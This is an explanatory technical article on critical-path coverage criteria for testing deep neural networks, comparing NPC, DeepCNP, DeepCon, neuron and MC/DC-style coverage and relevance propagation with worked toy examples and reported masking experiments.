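# Critical-Path Coverage in Deep Neural Network Testing: How It Works and Whether It Finds Faults or Predicts Robustness

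## Testing a neural network by looking inside it

Critical-path coverage is a technique for testing deep neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind image classifiers, malware detectors and the vision systems of self-driving cars. For each test input, the tester identifies the internal units in each layer that contributed most to the network's output. Together, these units form the input's critical path. A set of tests scores well if its inputs take many different paths, and the tester can also use the paths to create new inputs. *NPC* (Neuron Path Coverage; Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes two such scores, and *DeepCNP* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a test generator based on the same idea. Both use white-box testing, which means the tester reads a network's internal values as well as its inputs and outputs, and both borrow much of their reasoning from ordinary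 software testing.

### What a network computes

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on labelled examples. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class. The activations of these neurons are the class scores, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

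Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy network small enough to work through by hand. Two numbers, x₁ and x₂, go in. Three neurons, here called A, B and C, form the hidden layer (any layer between input and output), and all biases are zero:

- A = ReLU(4x₁ + x₂)
- B = ReLU(−2x₂)
- C = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

The next layer computes three weighted sums. In the original these feed a further layer, but they can serve here as the scores of three classes:

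- class 1: 2A − 7B + C
- class 2: 3A + 6B − 5C
- class 3: −A + 4B + 9C

The input (0, 1) gives A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The scores are 3, −2 and 8, so the network outputs "class 3".

### Wrong answers, and how a tester recognises them

A test suite is the set of inputs that a tester runs. Determining which outputs are wrong takes much more effort than running the inputs. Software engineers call whatever makes that determination an oracle. Many systems have no oracle that is easy to use, because checking an output means doing the system's work again; *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes this as the oracle problem. When the inputs are photographs, a person has to look at each one and write down what it shows.

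Researchers have tried to avoid that labour. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran several networks trained for the same task and treated a disagreement as a sign that at least one of them was wrong. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) observed in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that this method passes inputs that all the networks get wrong in the same way and flags some inputs that the network handled correctly. Sun and colleagues instead started from correctly labelled inputs and accepted the answer on a new input if it matched the answer on a labelled input within a fixed distance.

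An oracle of that second kind finds adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Pei and colleagues showed that a small change can have a large effect. In their example, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. A network's robustness is how well it keeps its correct output under perturbations within a stated limit.

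A natural error, unlike an adversarial input, is an unmodified, real input that the network gets wrong. In Pei and colleagues' setup, LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons, reached 98.96% accuracy on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which leaves about 104 natural errors. The distinction matters because most coverage studies up to 2021 had validated their scores on adversarial inputs, according to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021).

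Counting wrong outputs can mislead a tester. Each wrong output is a failure, the underlying defect is a fault, and one fault may cause hundreds of failures. A tester probably learns less from fifty failures on nearly identical sevens than from five on unrelated images. A programmer can point to a fault in ordinary code but not in a network, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated faults by clustering. They extracted image features from the misclassified inputs, grouped similar inputs, and counted each group as one fault. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) adopted the same estimate and called comparing testing methods by failure rates "highly misleading".

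### Why coverage makes sense for code

A coverage criterion is a rule for scoring how much of a system's possible internal behaviour a test suite has exercised. The idea comes from ordinary programs, and a five-line program shows its appeal. Suppose a town wants children under 12 to ride its buses free at all hours, and adults to pay 10, plus 4 at peak times.

```
def fare(age, peak):
    price = 10
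    if age < 12: price = 0
    if peak: price = price + 4
    return price
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test runs. A suite with only adult passengers never runs `price = 0`, so it could not reveal the mistake if the programmer had typed 1 there instead. Branch coverage is stricter and requires each `if` to come out both true and false. Two tests, `fare(8, False)` and `fare(30, True)`, fully satisfy both criteria, and they correctly return 0 and 14.

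The program still has a defect. A child at peak time pays 4, because the program applies the surcharge after the discount. Path coverage measures the share of complete routes through the program that the suite has taken. Two `if` lines make four routes, and the suite has taken two of them. A tester who wants to cover the rest must try `fare(8, True)`, which exposes the defect. But each such line doubles the number of routes, so twenty in a row make more than a million.

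All three criteria are based on the observation that a test cannot reveal a defect in a part of the program it never reaches. They also rely on an assumption, spelled out by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, that inputs covering the same part of the code either all fail or all pass. Full coverage does not prove a program correct, but some safety standards require it. According to *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018), the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires 100% statement coverage at two criticality levels.

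Code coverage is useless when applied directly to a neural network, because every image goes through the same multiplications. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of fifteen networks and measured 100% line coverage every time. A network's learned behavior is in its weights, and the Python code that multiplies them is the same whether the network is good or terrible.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

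Pei and colleagues therefore proposed to count neurons. Their neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold *t*:

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here *T* is the test suite, *N* is the set of neurons and out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*. (The formula in the original paper has "for all", but the text clearly describes "for at least one".) In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so the coverage is 0.625.

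Some evidence suggests that active neurons track what the network has learned. In LeNet-5, about 84 neurons were active for each digit. Two digits of the same class shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two digits of different classes. Neuron coverage also had room to increase after code coverage was complete, since ten random inputs that ran every line of code never covered more than 34% of the neurons.

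The toy network shows how the measure can fill up too early. The table gives four inputs and what they produce.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A, B, C | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, −2, 8 | class 3 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 2, 0 | −14, 12, 8 | class 2 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 2, 0, 0.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 | class 1 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | −0.8, 2.1, 0.5 | class 2 |

With a threshold of 0, the first input covers A and C and the second covers B. The two tests together reach 100% neuron coverage of the hidden layer, even though neither makes the network output "class 1".

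Sekhon and Fleming reached 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1, a 52-neuron digit classifier, with two inputs at a threshold of 0, and still found errors afterwards. Pei and colleagues had reported 57.7% for the same network on all 10,000 MNIST test images. Much of the gap must come from how coverage was measured, because Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs where needed and set the threshold at 0.75. A tester can therefore make a suite's coverage look high or low by changing the threshold, and no theory determines what it should be. Liu and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for building DeepCNP.

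Ma and colleagues tried to fix the measure by accounting for how strongly each neuron activates. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. Their k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and reports the share of all sections, across all neurons, that the test inputs reach. Suppose the training outputs range from 0 to 5 for A and from 0 to 2 for B and C, and *k* = 3. The first two inputs in the table cover one section of A, two of B and two of C, or 5 of 9 sections (56%). The third input, the first to produce class 1, also covers A's middle section and raises the score to 6 of 9, while neuron coverage was already 100% and could not rise.

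Their neuron boundary coverage looks outside the range. Each neuron has two corner regions, one below its training minimum and one above its maximum, and the score is the share of these regions that the suite reaches. None of the four inputs reaches any. The input (1.5, 0) does, because it drives A to 6, and the score becomes 1 of 6. (It can never pass 3 of 6 in this toy, because ReLU outputs do not go below zero.)

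Full coverage is much harder to reach on these scores. An input lands in at most one section per neuron, so covering every section with *k* = 10,000 takes at least 10,000 inputs. On LeNet-4, another small digit classifier, the MNIST test set covered 39.7% of the sections at that setting and 9.1% of the corner regions. When Ma and colleagues added an equal number of adversarial images, the figures rose to 52.3% and 16.2%. They took the rise as a sign that higher coverage may improve the chance of detecting defects. However, the suite had also doubled in size, and adding inputs of any kind can raise these scores but never lower them.

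### From neurons to paths

The fourth input in the table activates A and B together, which no earlier input did. Yet neuron coverage stays at 100% and 3-multisection coverage stays at 6 of 9, because each neuron, taken alone, is in a section that the suite had already reached. Finer sections do not solve this problem, because they still treat each neuron separately. The network reaches "class 2" in a new way, with A supplying 0.9 of the winning score and B supplying 1.2, whereas on (0, −1) the whole score came from B. As in the bus fare example, the earlier tests covered every part but not this combination. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) criticizes such criteria more generally for ignoring how neurons depend on one another.

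Ma and colleagues score a test suite by counting combinations of active neurons. They list the *k* most active neurons in each layer for each input, then count the different lists. On VGG-19, an image classifier with about 16,000 neurons, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different lists even with *k* = 1, so the score measured little more than the number of photographs.

Xie and colleagues argue that a coarse criterion misses decision logic, while a very fine one requires huge numbers of inputs that mostly trigger the same logic with small differences. By then, several studies had also questioned whether the existing scores tracked defects. Xie and colleagues proposed keeping, in each layer, the neurons that contributed most to the decision on a given input, rather than recording which neurons were active. They liken the result to a path through a program's control flow graph, the diagram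 of the routes the program can take. An active neuron may contribute little to the decision. On (0.3, 0.8), both A and C are active, but A supplies 4 of the 4.5 points for class 1 and C only 0.5. A path built from contributions could drop C, and two inputs that differ only in such minor neurons would then count as the same behaviour.

### The coverage argument

The case for path coverage, carried all the way to a claim about robustness, needs four premises. Some come from the work on paths and others from the older literature on neuron coverage. Together they make up the coverage argument:

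1. **Critical paths capture decision logic.** The neurons that contributed most to an answer represent how the network reached it. Xie and colleagues expect inputs that the network handles alike to have similar paths, and inputs that it handles differently to have different ones.
2. **The score measures how much of that logic a suite exercises.** When a new input raises the coverage, the suite has reached decision logic that it had not reached before.
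3. **Exercising more of the logic reveals more faults.** Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, identify this as the assumption beneath the use of coverage to generate tests: the more widely a suite explores a model's behaviour, the likelier it is to uncover errors.
4. **Coverage therefore bears on robustness.** Sun and colleagues wrote in 2018 that testing under proper coverage criteria must help developers "quantify network robustness", and Ma and colleagues hoped that their criteria would help people build more robust systems.

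## What a critical path is and how it is found

Path-based criteria are the most common type for feedforward networks, in which information moves from layer to layer without loops. Guo and colleagues classed 35.4% of the criteria they surveyed as path-based, slightly more than the 33.3% that score neurons one at a time. But only three of the 17 path-based criteria start from critical paths as Xie and colleagues define them. Most of the others record which neurons were active, or measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data.

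### Paths made of on and off states

The most literal definition of a path through a network is a list of which neurons were on. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, call this list the activation pattern. It has a 1 for each neuron with an output above zero and a 0 for each of the others. ReLU works like an `if` statement, and the pattern records the outcome of each one, so Sun and colleagues equate one activation pattern with one execution path of a program.

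Each pattern also has its own formula for the class scores, which applies to every input with that pattern. In the toy network, whenever A and C are on and B is off, the score for class 1 is 2(4x₁ + x₂) + (−x₁ + x₂), which simplifies to 7x₁ + 3x₂.

A network can have too many patterns to test them all. Each of its *n* neurons can be on or off, so there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns. The toy network has three hidden neurons and therefore at most eight patterns, of which six occur over whole regions of the input space. (All three neurons are off only at the point (0, 0). They are never all on, because B and C are both on only when x₁ and x₂ are both negative, and then A is off.) For LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons, the upper limit has 81 digits. Safety coverage, a criterion from 2018, requires one test for every pattern. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and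 colleagues, 2019) describes it as computationally intractable.

Even with unlimited time, a tester would have a second problem, because an activation pattern does not show how each neuron affected the answer. The inputs (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.8) have the same pattern, with A and C on and B off, so they count as the same path even though they get different answers. On (0, 1), C adds 9 points to the winning score and A subtracts 1, while on (0.3, 0.8), A supplies nearly all of the winning score.

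### Shorter sequences, and pairs borrowed from avionics

DeepPath, proposed in 2019, reduces the number of paths by limiting their length. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that DeepPath treats the network as a weighted directed graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. A path is a sequence of *l* neurons, one from each of *l* consecutive layers. According to Guo and colleagues, a test covers a path's state when it produces that state's exact sequence of on and off neurons.

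A sequence of *l* neurons has 2ˡ possible states. Three fully connected layers of 100 neurons contain a million sequences of length three, each with eight states, so a criterion that counts every state of every sequence has eight million items to cover. Any one input puts each sequence into exactly one state, so it covers at most an eighth of the items. Adding a fourth layer of 100 neurons multiplies the number of items by 200. The criterion also doesn't directly consider connection weights, so a sequence whose weights are near zero counts as much as one that carries most of the signal.

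Sun and colleagues took a different rule from ordinary software. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a requirement for aircraft software in the DO-178C standard. It applies to decisions made up of several conditions, such as "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Trying every combination of the three conditions takes eight tests. MC/DC requires only that each condition be shown to change the outcome by itself, and Sun and colleagues do this with four:

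| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, and the decision changes. The same is true of tests 3 and 4 for the second condition, and of tests 1 and 4 for the third.

In the network version, a neuron in one layer is the condition and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. A neuron has a sign change between two inputs if it is on for one and off for the other. It has a value change if its value moves by an amount the tester considers significant, such as a factor of two. Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria. The toy network can illustrate each one, with the sum for a class as the decision.

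| Criterion | What happens in the first layer | What happens to the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | One neuron switches and the rest keep their states | It changes sign | From (0.3, 0.8) to (−1, 1), A switches off and class 2 goes from 3.5 to −10 |
| Value-sign | Values change, but no neuron switches | It changes sign | From (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.8), class 2 goes from −2 to 3.5 |
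| Sign-value | One neuron switches and the rest keep their states | It keeps its sign but changes greatly | From (0, −1) to (0.1, −0.1), A switches on and class 2 goes from 12 to 2.1 |
| Value-value | Values change, but no neuron switches | It keeps its sign but changes greatly | From (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.8), class 3 goes from 8 to 2.5 |

The coverage score is the share of neuron pairs for which the suite contains two suitable inputs. The number of pairs between two adjacent layers is the product of their widths, which is manageable. One of the digit classifiers in the 2019 experiments had hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which gives 3,490 pairs without the input layer, compared with up to 2¹⁵² activation patterns. Sun and colleagues reached 99.7% sign-sign coverage on it. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2021) object in *DeepCon* that the method does not scale easily, because testing one neuron's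 influence requires holding the states of its neighbours fixed. However, Sun and colleagues exceeded 90% sign-sign coverage on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, by using a gradient search instead of an exact solver.

Pairs solve much of the counting problem, but they do not identify the neurons responsible for a particular answer. A covered pair is evidence that one neuron can influence another in the next layer for some two inputs, though the effect may never reach the output. Sun and colleagues came close to a notion of importance when they tried a version of sign-sign coverage that takes less computation. It keeps only the ten incoming connections with the largest weights for each neuron, and it gave comparable results. But a large weight contributes nothing when the neuron it comes from is off, so importance has to depend on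 the input as well as on the weights.

### Relevance, and how to trace it backwards

Xie and colleagues measure importance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique for explaining which parts of an input led a network to its answer. The calculation starts with the score of the winning class and works backwards. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, and a neuron that feeds several others receives a share from each of them:

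$$R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_{i \leftarrow j}, \qquad R_i^{(l)} = \sum_{j} R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Here *i* is a neuron in layer *l*, *j* is a neuron in the layer above, and $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of *j*'s relevance that goes to *i*. Since each step only divides up what is already there, the total stays the same in every layer. This is the conservation rule:

$$\sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = g_f(x) \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

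where $g_f(x)$ is the winning score for input *x*. A positive relevance is evidence for the winning class, and a negative one is evidence against it.

The two equations do not determine the size of each share, so LRP needs a further rule. A simple one makes the shares proportional to activation times weight. On the toy input (0.3, 0.8), A then receives 4 of the 4.5 points for class 1, C receives the other 0.5, and B receives nothing because it is off.

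The next step back divides these amounts between the two inputs. A's sum was 4x₁ + x₂, or 1.2 + 0.8, so its relevance of 4 splits into 2.4 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂. C's sum was −0.3 + 0.8, so its 0.5 splits into −0.3 and 0.8. In total x₁ has 2.1 and x₂ has 2.4, which again adds up to 4.5. (It comes out exactly because the toy network has no biases. In a real network the biases can absorb part of the relevance under this rule.)

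The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Khakzar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one version of LRP, α1β0, produced the same explanation after the experimenters replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers. Its explanations therefore cannot depend much on what the network learned.

### The α-critical path

Given relevance values for every layer, NPC finds the path of an input as follows:

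1. Sort the neurons in each layer from the most relevant to the least.
2. Discard the neurons whose relevance is zero or negative.
3. Starting from the top, add up relevance until the sum exceeds α times the winning score.
4. Keep the neurons in that sum as the layer's critical neurons.

The parameter α controls how much of the score the selected neurons must account for. Xie and colleagues call the result the α-critical decision path and write it as

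$$p = \langle s_1, \dots, s_{n-1} \rangle, \quad \text{with } R_j^{(l_i)} > 0 \text{ for all } j \in s_i \text{ and } \sum_{j \in s_i} R_j^{(l_i)} > \alpha \cdot g_f(x)$$

where *sᵢ* is the set of selected neurons in layer *i*. The path begins at the input layer and ends at the last layer before the output.

Suppose the winning score is 10 and a layer has five neurons with relevances of 5, 2.5, 2, 1 and −0.5. They add up to 10, as the conservation rule requires. Xie and colleagues tried α at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and those settings give:

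| α | The sum must exceed | Relevances selected | Their sum | Critical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 5, 2.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 5, 2.5, 2 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5, 2.5, 2 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 5, 2.5, 2, 1 | 10.5 | 4 |

Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 changes nothing here, because adding the third neuron already brings the sum above both limits. At α = 1, the selection works only because one neuron has negative relevance, so the positive values add up to more than 10. In a layer with no negative relevance, the positive values add up to exactly the winning score, so no set can exceed it and the formula has no solution. The software presumably then keeps every neuron with positive relevance.

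α is a share of the score, not the percentage of neurons to keep, and the number of neurons needed to reach that share varies widely. The Chinese slides *FNN模型正确性测试及测试样本生成*, by DeepCNP's first author, Weiguang Liu (2024), describe α as the percentage of neurons. Xie and colleagues call the average percentage of neurons selected per layer the width of the path. They measured it on five networks: two for CIFAR-10, one for MNIST digits, one for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and one for ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

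| Data and network | α = 0.7 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SADL-1 | 9.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SADL-2 | 20.9% | 27.2% | 36.3% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 10.2% | 13.3% | 17.9% | 33.8% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 23.0% | 29.6% | 38.2% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 41.1% | 51.9% | 65.9% | 98.8% |

The same α can produce paths of very different widths. For VGG16 at α = 0.8, the paths include 13.3% of each layer on CIFAR-10 and 51.9% on ImageNet. At α = 1 on ImageNet, the path includes nearly the whole network. Xie and colleagues warn that if every neuron is on the path, every input has the same path, so paths cannot be used to distinguish one decision from another.

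On the toy network, the method separates the two inputs that the activation pattern did not distinguish. With α = 0.7, the hidden-layer part of the path is {C} for (0, 1), because C's relevance of 9 exceeds the limit of 5.6. For (0.3, 0.8) it is {A}, because A's relevance of 4 exceeds the limit of 3.15.

### A sequence of sets

A critical path consists of one set of neurons for each layer. It does not record which connections carried the relevance, so it is not defined as a chain in which each neuron passes its signal to the next. Guo and colleagues describe NPC as connecting critical neurons across layers, but two neurons in neighbouring sets may be unrelated.

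Suppose the winning score is 10 and α = 0.7, so the limit is 7. An upper layer has two neurons, P with a relevance of 8 and Q with 2. P alone passes the limit, so the set for that layer is {P}. In the layer below, P's relevance is split equally among five neurons, which get 1.6 each, while all of Q's goes to a single neuron, T. T's relevance of 2 is the highest in its layer, so T enters the set first, followed by four of the others. T is therefore on the path even though its relevance comes only from Q, which is not on the path, and T may have no connection to P.

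This limits the comparison with a program, where each step of a path leads to the next. It also means that two inputs could share a critical path while the signal travels along different connections. The definition isn't wrong, though, because T did contribute 2 of the 10 points, through Q.

Some later work keeps the connections between neurons. In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use paths that include both activation values and connections. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) study vision transformers, a newer family of image networks. They look for a path of neurons from input to output and score the neurons by their joint influence on the result. The older DeepCon also selects connections, using simpler arithmetic than relevance propagation.

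### DeepCon: output times weight

Zhou and colleagues define a neuron's contribution to a neuron in the next layer as its output multiplied by the weight of the connection. In their example, three neurons feed the winning output:

| Output | Weight | Contribution | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.25, a criterion based only on outputs would keep the first and third neurons. DeepCon rescales the nonzero contributions to each neuron so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then applies the same threshold and keeps the second and third neurons. The second neuron has the smallest output, but it contributes more than the first because its weight is large.

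The procedure then moves to the two neurons it kept, applies the same test to the connections that feed them, and continues back to the input. An unbroken chain therefore connects everything it selects to the output. In the example, one input activates 6 of the network's 15 connections, so the coverage is 40%.

Because the rescaling depends only on how contributions compare with one another, DeepCon can drop a neuron that contributed almost as much as the strongest one. If three neurons contribute 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the rescaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0, and DeepCon drops the third. NPC would keep all three at any of its usual settings (α = 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9). If the contributions are 10, 0.2 and 0.1, DeepCon drops the second and third neurons, and NPC would do the same at those settings.

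### Learned gates

Interpretability researchers had already used the idea of a critical path before NPC. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, find their paths by optimization. They attach a gate to each unit, a number that multiplies the unit's output, and then search for gates that are as small as possible while the network still gives nearly the same output. Khakzar and colleagues write the objective as

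$$\min_{\Lambda}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(x; \Lambda \odot a)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

where Φ(*x*) is the original output, *a* holds the activations, Λ holds the gates λₖ, and ⊙ means that each gate multiplies its own unit. The first term is the penalty for changing the output, and the second is the penalty for leaving gates open. A larger γ closes more of them. The units that remain open form the critical path. In the networks they tested, Wang and colleagues place the gates on the output channels of convolutional layers. A channel is a whole grid of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image, so this path is coarser than a list of single neurons.

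On VGG-16, the method removed about 87% of the units without changing the prediction, according to Khakzar and colleagues. They object that the smaller network may reach the same answer differently from the original. Closing one gate changes the sums in the next layer, which can activate a neuron that was inactive.

This can happen in the toy network if its three class sums pass through ReLU into a further layer, as they do in the original version. On (0.1, −0.1), the first sum is 2 × 0.3 − 7 × 0.2 = −0.8, so that neuron is off. If B's gate closes, the sum becomes 0.6 and the neuron switches on. The neuron can then be included in the critical path for this input, even though its output was zero before the gate closed.

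To measure how often this happens, Khakzar and colleagues ran several selectors on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and looked at the top 10% of neurons that each selected. When the gates started fully open, as in the 2018 work, about 8% of those neurons had been off in the original run. When the gates started from random values, the selected paths matched the originally active neurons much less closely. The researchers also built a pruning algorithm to search for bad solutions to the same kind of objective, and about 69% of its top neurons had been off in the original run.

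Khakzar and colleagues concluded that a critical path should be based on neurons' contributions to the output, and they tested two ways of computing them. The faster one multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which estimates how much the output would change if the neuron were removed. The other replaces that gradient with its average as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. Both give zero to any neuron that was off, so an inactive neuron cannot count as critical. However, the faster method takes the absolute value, so it can select a neuron that strongly lowers the winning class's score, which NPC would leave out. Khakzar and colleagues also rank all neurons in the network together, while NPC selects within each layer, so every layer is represented on the path.

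### DeepCNP: outputs over the training data

Liu and colleagues derive DeepCNP's paths from the distribution of neuron outputs over the training data, partly to avoid hand-set activation thresholds. In the 2024 slides, Weiguang Liu had praised NPC for the same reason, since it extracts paths from training samples, and had named test generation as the next step for such criteria. DeepCNP uses its paths for that purpose. With NPC, the tester still has to choose α, just as DeepCon requires a choice of threshold and learned gates require a choice of γ.

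Outputs over training data can show that a neuron is typically active for a class, but they do not by themselves show how the neuron affects the class's score. A selector based on these outputs could rate a neuron as important because it responds strongly to nearly every handwritten seven, even if its connection to the score for "seven" has a weight close to zero. Relevance propagation would assign that neuron almost no relevance.

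### Where the selectors disagree

The table compares several of these ideas on the toy network by listing the hidden neurons that each one would select for three inputs. DeepCNP has no column because the toy network has no training data, but the ranking by output gives an idea of what a selector misses if it doesn't use the weights. The last column gives the smallest set of neurons that keeps the network's answer when all others are set to zero, a simplified version of what the learned gates are meant to find.

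| Input | Answer | On | Largest output | DeepCon (threshold 0.25) | NPC (α = 0.7) | Smallest set that keeps the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | class 3 | A, C | A and C tie | C | C | C |
| (0.3, 0.8) | class 1 | A, C | A | A | A | A and C |
| (0.1, −0.1) | class 2 | A, B | A | B | A and B | either A or B |

The second row shows a weakness in NPC's definition. Relevance propagation starts from the winning score alone, and C adds only 0.5 to that score. But C also lowers class 2's score by 2.5. Without C, the three scores would be 4, 6 and −2, and the network would answer "class 2". The critical path at α = 0.7 or 0.8 therefore omits a neuron that the answer depends on. (At 0.9 it includes C, because A's relevance of 4 is just below the limit of 4.05.) A method that traces only the winning score may overlook neurons that matter because they lower a rival class's score. Xie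 and colleagues' masking tests, which set groups of neurons to zero and check whether the answer changes, are a way to find out how often this happens in real networks.

In the third row, A and B both support class 2, and either one would be enough. NPC keeps both because both contributed. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient set may drop one of them, and the choice may depend on small details of the optimization. That seems acceptable for a short explanation, but it is a drawback for a coverage score, because two nearly identical inputs could get different paths and appear to exercise different logic.

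The disagreements may be smaller in practice than these examples suggest. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the filters with the largest average activation for cat images also contributed most to the "cat" score, and the same was true for dogs. On VGG-16, Khakzar and colleagues found that gates that started fully open selected paths fairly similar to those from averaged gradients, while gates with random starting values did not. Their two contribution methods differed mostly in the early layers and agreed increasingly towards the final ones.

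## Whether a critical path carries the network's decision

The first premise of the coverage argument is that critical paths capture how the network reached its answer. Xie and colleagues tested this by masking neurons, which means setting their outputs to zero. For each training image, they masked the critical neurons and checked whether the predicted class changed, then repeated the test with all the other neurons masked instead. If the premise is right, masking the critical neurons should change most predictions and masking the rest should change few.

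Their measure is the inconsistency rate, the share of images for which the masked network gives a different answer from the original:

$$\text{Inc}(X) = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \neq f_m(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the original prediction and *f*ₘ(*x*) is the prediction after masking. The correct label plays no part.

### Masking the path and masking the rest

At α = 0.8, the five networks gave these results:

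| Data and network | Neurons on the path | Predictions changed by masking the path | Predictions changed by masking the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SADL-1 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, SADL-2 | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 13.3% | 100% | 1.5% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 29.6% | 100% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 51.9% | 99.8% | 13.9% |

The results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 fit the premise very well. Masking the critical path, which held 13.3% of the neurons, changed every prediction, while masking the other 86.7% changed 1.5% of predictions. A narrower path (α = 0.7) held 10.2% of the neurons, but masking the rest changed 12.1% of predictions, so it left out neurons that some predictions depended on.

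The same architecture on ImageNet is much less convincing. The path takes up half the network, and the other half still matters for about one image in seven. Raising α to 0.9 widens the path to 65.9% and barely helps, since masking the remaining third changes 13.2% of predictions. (Xie and colleagues summarize the rates for the rest as 0% to 3%, which doesn't fit these figures.)

Interpretability researchers call the two halves of this experiment comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much a prediction changes when the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency is how well the prediction holds when only those features remain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both among several measures of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026)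 points out that these measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

Two of the toy inputs from the previous section show how the two tests can give different results. On (0.3, 0.8), masking the path {A} changes the answer, as it should, but so does masking C. On (0.1, −0.1), where either A or B is enough, keeping only A would preserve the answer, but masking A would not change it. Running both tests, as Xie and colleagues did, is therefore much better than running only one.

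### Which neurons on the path matter

Xie and colleagues also sorted the critical neurons in each layer by relevance, divided them into five equal groups, and masked one group at a time. They set α between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the network. The table gives the share of predictions that changed.

| Data and network | Top fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SADL-1 | 99.1% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 79.7% | 49.0% |
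| CIFAR-10, SADL-2 | 9.1% | 7.7% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 97.9% | 84.1% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 22.6% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 100.0% | 99.5% | 78.7% | 42.9% | 16.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 73.2% | 27.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% | 6.2% |

In every network, the effect shrinks from each group to the next. This decline is better evidence for the premise than the 100% rates, because the groups are the same size and differ in relevance. Even the last fifth can matter. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, masking that fifth (about 3.6% of each layer) changed 22.6% of predictions, whereas masking everything outside the path at the same α changed 0.1%.

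SADL-2 is the exception, since masking its whole path changed 100% of predictions but masking the top fifth changed only 9.1%. Xie and colleagues conclude that all the neurons on its path are important. The path could also be highly redundant, like A and B in the toy example, so that the remaining neurons preserve the prediction when one group is masked.

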